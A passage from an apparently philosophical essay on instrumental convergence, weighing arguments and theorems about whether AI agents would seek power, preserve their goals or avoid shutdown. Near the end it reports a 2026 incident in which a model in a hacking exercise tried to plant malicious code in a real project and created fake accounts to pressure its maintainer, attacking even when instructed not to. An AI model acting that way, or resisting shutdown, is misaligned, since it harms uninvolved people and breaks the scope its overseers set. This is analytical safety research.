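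But the reader's conclusion doesn't follow from Gallow's assumptions either. Suppose Sia has two moves to turn a dial. On her first move, she can turn it up one notch, turn it down one notch, or build a tool. On her second, she turns it up or down, by ten notches if she has the tool and by one if she doesn't. That makes six plans, two of which begin with building the tool. If her desires for the six resulting worlds are independent and come from the same distribution, each plan is equally likely to be best. She therefore has a 1/3 chance of building the tool, so she isn't biased toward any of the three opening moves. If instead she cares only about the dial, and wants it as high as possible or as low as possible, she will always build the tool. If she wants the dial to end up where it started, she will never build it.

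So the disagreement is mostly about independence. If Sia's desires are independent, learning that she loves a world with a billion paperclips gives us no evidence about whether she would like a world with a billion and one. But most of the goals people discuss in this debate, such as making paperclips or calculating pi, give similar worlds similar value. Anyone who thinks Sia might well have a goal like that has to reject independence, because learning that she loves one world full of paperclips would make it more likely that she loves a similar one. Gallow told his critics that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked them for a better one. That is a fair request, but I don't think ignorance about Sia's goals justifies assuming independence.

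Other philosophers have tried to strengthen the case for convergence by adding assumptions about the agent's circumstances. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, responding to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, accept that some traditional convergence arguments may fail if we are totally ignorant of an AI's goals. But they point out that AI systems might face hostile conditions, where people constantly replace them with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. A desire for power or self-preservation would then be more likely to lead to catastrophe. On this view, the danger depends partly on how people treat AI systems, which Gallow's general results don't specify.

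*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends self-preservation without relying on any bias in random desires. As in Bostrom's argument, an agent whose goal requires it to keep operating loses something if people shut it down early. The argument applies only to agents with such goals, and whether they would resist shutdown still depends on the downsides of resisting and the odds of success.

### The timing problem

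Gallow finds that a rational agent is biased towards only one item on Bostrom's list, preserving its own desires. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject even that in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality, and they argue that an agent can drop a goal without violating means-rationality.

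In a simplified version of an example from Southan, Ward and Semler, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day but doesn't press the button, so on the second day she no longer has the goal and leaves the wall unfinished. She did what the goal required while she had it, and they conclude that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had.

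Their argument fits a common view of what instrumental rationality requires. Suppose a student wants to pass an exam and believes that he has to study, but doesn't intend to. On the "wide-scope" view, only this combination of attitudes is irrational, so he can avoid irrationality by deciding to study or by no longer wanting to pass. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes an objection to this view. The student could also escape the combination by giving up his belief that he has to study, and that seems less rational than the other two options. If so, being rational takes more than avoiding the combination, and showing that Marian avoided it doesn't fully show that she was rational.

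A more direct objection is that when Marian decides not to press the button, she fails to take a necessary means to a goal she still has. She wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses. Southan, Ward and Semler reply that it is normally irrational to make sure that you will later lack the means to your goal, but not when the missing means is the goal itself. By the time the wall goes unpainted, Marian no longer wants it to be blue, so this doesn't frustrate any goal she has then.

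I don't think this reply works, because people can be irrational about means before they fail, or without ever failing. Someone who wants to be in Paris tomorrow and burns her only ticket tonight is irrational tonight, even if a stranger unexpectedly gives her another in the morning. Likewise, Marian's mistake, if she makes one, happens when she leaves the button alone.

Critics on LessWrong also argued that the timing problem affects only short-sighted agents. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can choose between two acts that each produce ten paperclips today, but one will also make it want cakes instead of paperclips. If it counts only today's paperclips, it has no reason to prefer either act, but if it counts all the paperclips there will ever be, it will avoid the act that changes its goal. Southan answered that short-sightedness is irrelevant because the argument is about what rationality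 requires, not what any agent will do. Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and so is usually rational, but claimed only that abandoning a goal is not irrational.

This narrower claim is compatible with some of what Gallow says. He doesn't hold that rational agents must always keep their desires. In his four-world case, Sia has a 1/3 chance of changing hers, which she does when the world she likes best is the one where she changes them.

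The two positions conflict over the other two-thirds of cases. Gallow's worlds include the whole of history, so Sia's present desires already cover what happens after she has changed. If she prefers a future in which she keeps her desires, changing them has a lower expected utility by the desires she has when she chooses. In Gallow's model that makes the change irrational, even though she won't regret it later. Anyone defending the timing argument here would have to reject expected utility as an account of means-rationality, or deny that having a goal involves ranking whole futures. In discussing the paper, Southan named the nature of having a goal as the best place to look for a challenge to the argument.

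The timing problem would therefore matter most for an agent whose goals guide it only for as long as it has them. Even if the argument succeeds, people might build systems that hold on to their goals. Southan accepts this, but notes that the claim would then be about particular kinds of AI, whereas the convergence thesis was supposed to cover any superintelligence, however alien. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of how language models behave at different stages of training, treats both Gallow's paper and the timing problem as changing what researchers have to show by experiment, but not as removing the safety concern.

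## Whether most goals favour power, and whether trained goals are like random ones

Gallow's bias towards choices that allow more choices later resembles a result in machine learning. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that, in a certain sense, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open, and so to avoid shutdown. Most later theorems about power-seeking build on this one.

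### Reshuffling the rewards

The agents in the theorem move from state to state and collect a reward in each. The theorem compares two acts that lead to separate sets of states, where the futures available after the first act include a copy of those available after the second, with only the states relabelled. For any assignment of rewards to states, the first act is best under at least as many of the possible reshufflings of those rewards as the second. This holds however heavily the agent discounts later rewards.

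Shutdown matters here because these models usually represent it as a single state that the agent never leaves. Any other region where the agent can stay in one state indefinitely contains a copy of that option, and usually other options too.

The result is easiest to see with a very patient agent, which cares about later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. It goes to the best state it can reach and stays there, because the rewards along the way hardly matter. Suppose it can either shut down or enter a room with three states, any of which it can stay in, and the four states have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, so the agent shuts down in those six cases and enters the room in the other 18. If the rewards are instead drawn independently from a single continuous distribution, shutdown still has the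 highest reward 1 time in 4. With 99 other states, it would have the highest reward 1 time in 100.

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power by how well it could do from its current position, averaged over the reward functions it might have. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

### Power as a range of probabilities

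Tarsney points out that theorems of this kind assume the agent's goal is to maximise a sum of rewards collected over time. In his own partial defence of convergence, the agent can rank final outcomes in any way. He defines power as the range of outcome probabilities that an agent can bring about.

Someone who can only toss a fair coin can bring about only a 50% chance of heads and a 50% chance of tails. If she can also place the coin heads up, she has more power, although this doesn't help if she wants tails. If she can place it either way up, she is better off whichever she wants. In general, when one range of achievable probabilities contains another, no agent does worse with the larger range and some do better, so an agent with random desires is more likely than not to choose it. When the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, as it does when she can place the coin either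 way up, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it.

The mathematics is elementary, as Tarsney acknowledges, but it covers several items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives keeps its other options, and it can usually get roughly the same result as dying by doing nothing. An agent that acquires information without giving anything up can ignore it. Money and computing power fit less neatly, because treating them as useful for any goal requires a lot of idealisation.

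Agents would also take risks to gain power. An agent that expects a utility of 0.8 from the smaller range and 0.9 from the larger will accept up to a one-in-nine chance of an outcome worth nothing in order to get the larger.

But real choices rarely have this form, because most acts open up some possibilities and close off others. Having more options then doesn't always make an act more attractive. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can accept a gamble with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of three outcomes, or keep two other gambles available. One of those has chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other has chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, the first gamble in the pair becomes identical to the single gamble, and the second is an extra option. Yet any agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will take the single gamble, and that preference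 is exactly as likely as its opposite, so the extra option doesn't make agents more likely to choose the pair.

### Why power can't always be ranked

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will choose. An example with four outcomes shows why. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The other option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. An easily pleased agent values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0.

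| Agent | Expected utility of ruling out an outcome | Expected utility of boosting an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | 1/2 + 2 × 1/6 = 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Not knowing an agent's goals leaves open whether it is easy or hard to please. If nearly all the goals it might have would make it easy to please, it will almost certainly rule out some outcome. If nearly all would make it hard to please, it will almost certainly make some outcome more likely. In both cases, each outcome is equally likely to be the exceptional one, so both fit Tarsney's idea of random desires. A complete ranking would have to put one option above the other or rank them equally, so the prediction based on it would be wrong in at least one case.

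Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because its range contains every other range. Near-absolute power is almost as good. If an agent could give any outcome a 97% chance and each of the others 1%, the easily pleased agent would have an expected utility of 0.99 and the hard-to-please agent 0.97.

How much an agent would risk for such power still depends on what it wants. Without that power, the hard-to-please agent can expect only 1/2, so it would accept nearly even odds of ending up with nothing. The easily pleased agent can already get 1 by ruling out the bad outcome, so it wouldn't take any risk. Tarsney allows for this, saying that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless their prospects were already very good or the downsides were very large. He thinks convergence is more informative about a system with a realistic chance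 of controlling almost everything than about one that has to live among powerful rivals.

Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from somebody else. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever any of the others suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney leaves open how often that would lead an agent to disempower others, and the argument for catastrophe depends on the answer.

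His conclusions support convergence more than Gallow's do, partly because he doesn't require independence. Learning that an agent likes one outcome can therefore be evidence that it is easily pleased, though not special evidence about similar outcomes, since he treats all outcomes as interchangeable. Any forecast based on counting reshuffled rewards depends on that interchangeability, but his results about one range containing another don't.

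The more important difference from Gallow is that Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes. Different acts can therefore lead to the same outcome, which allows one range to contain another. In Gallow's grand-world decisions, each world includes the act that led to it. A world where the agent survives and then does nothing is different from one where it dies, so neither range contains the other and Tarsney's results don't apply. Tarsney responds that, if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it, so some tendency towards power may remain. That seems reasonable for random desires, but developers who train a system to avoid seizing control are trying to make the dislike much more likely.

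### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues support the wrong premise. Their theorem is about avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent might want to keep its options open to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Thorstad accepts that shutdown avoidance would matter if a system were already trying to take control, because people couldn't then just switch it off. He is right that the proof covers only shutdown avoidance. But resisting shutdown can be dangerous even if a system doesn't want control, because people would also deal with most other faults in its goals by switching it off.

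He also doubts that the threat would be hard to remove. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. In the example of the patient agent, if Dreamland had nine states and the room had three, the best of the twelve would be in Dreamland 3 times in 4. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would then enter Dreamland.

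If defenders of the theorem accept this, they could easily solve the problem by saying instead that a sophisticated agent would recognise all nine states as much like shutdown and value them accordingly. Thorstad finds that plausible, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, and the argument that they would avoid shutdown relied on that number. This is a serious problem for counting states, but not for Bostrom's simpler argument for self-preservation, because an agent that wants paperclips would not be swayed by any number of sheep.

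Thorstad's remaining objection is that agents act on their own values, not on reshuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to reshuffle these numbers, 18 make one of the crimes his favourite option. But he didn't get his values by shuffling, so it doesn't follow that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the percentage without making him any more dangerous.

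This objection is the most fundamental because it applies however we count the states. We can use the count to predict what an agent will do only if the process that gives the agent its goals is about as likely to produce one reshuffling as another. Turner and colleagues don't model that process.

By 2026 Turner was putting more weight on the agent, arguing that convergence always depends on how an AI makes decisions and not just on which plans are possible. He was responding to the claim that hard tasks are themselves dangerous, because a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some enormous technological feat would very probably kill everyone if carried out. Turner answered that a real system doesn't have to pick plans at random. A system that rejects dangerous plans will succeed less often than one that selects only for success. How much less often depends on the world,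 but whether the system rejects those plans anyway depends on how it makes decisions. Turner doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be safe, and he allows that training hard for success might by default produce systems that choose dangerous plans.

One critic replied that counting possibilities can be a good guide. If an open door connects two containers of gas, hardly any arrangements of the particles put more than 55% of them on one side. Someone who slides the door shut will fail to trap that many on one side, even though a fast enough device could do it by tracking the particles. The prediction works because people don't close doors in a way that favours the rare arrangements. But developers train AI systems to favour some goals over others, so the comparison with gas holds only to the extent that developers fail to instil the goals they want.

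### Goals that come from training

Thorstad expects training to work well enough to prevent a catastrophe. He grants that systems will be misaligned to some degree, since even one that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count. But a catastrophe would require a far more misaligned system, such as one that hardly cared whether humanity was disempowered, or one that valued something else so much that it outweighed this concern.

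Training has gone wrong in many cases. Developers who wanted a system to stack a red brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red brick over instead. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials.

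Thorstad answers that many of the real examples involve very simple systems, and that people wouldn't have to give a superintelligence such crude instructions. He adds that language models already show a good understanding of morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. Its answer was no, and it gave the right moral reasons.

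That exchange shows only how a model answers a question about an act, and there is now evidence that what a model does while working on a task can differ from what it says. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concerns a test that the institute, a British government body, ran in July 2026. During a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

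Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools. They gave the model up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The more pieces they included, the more often the model said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task. But it attacked just as often, including in every run they observed with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people.

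So a good answer about tumours is weak evidence of what a model will do partway through a long, difficult task. Dung's distinction between moral ability and moral motivation may explain the gap between what a model says and what it does, but false beliefs may also have contributed. Mythos 5 often concluded, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, though they describe their evidence for that suspicion as indirect.

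The model pursued a harmful means because it would help with a goal, which fits one part of the convergence thesis. But people had assigned that goal, and the exercise was about hacking, so the incident doesn't show what a wide range of final goals would favour. It also involved a harmful shortcut in a single task, which is far from seeking permanent control over humanity. If the suspicion about training is right, many systems might come to share a tendency to finish tasks at other people's expense. They would share it because developers had trained them in similar ways, not because any rational agent would do the same.

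Results also differed between models. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. When Mythos 5 held back, the reasons it wrote out were mainly practical obstacles, whereas the other two models mainly cited harm or the limits of the task. This seems to support Thorstad's view that training can give a system something like scruples. However, the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is due to that.

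Debates about random goals tend to neglect how an agent understands its surroundings, which Mythos 5 got wrong when it misjudged who was real. Wang (2025), in *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?*, argues that the usual case for catastrophe assumes that an AI would represent the workings of the world much as humans do. A system with a very different picture might see no use in the kinds of power that people worry about, or in any kind we would recognise. It might also find kinds that nobody has thought to guard against, so Wang treats the possibility as both a weakness in the argument and a further source of risk. Today's language models learn largely from human writing, which probably keeps their picture of the world fairly close to ours. A system that learned mainly by exploring might have a much less human picture.
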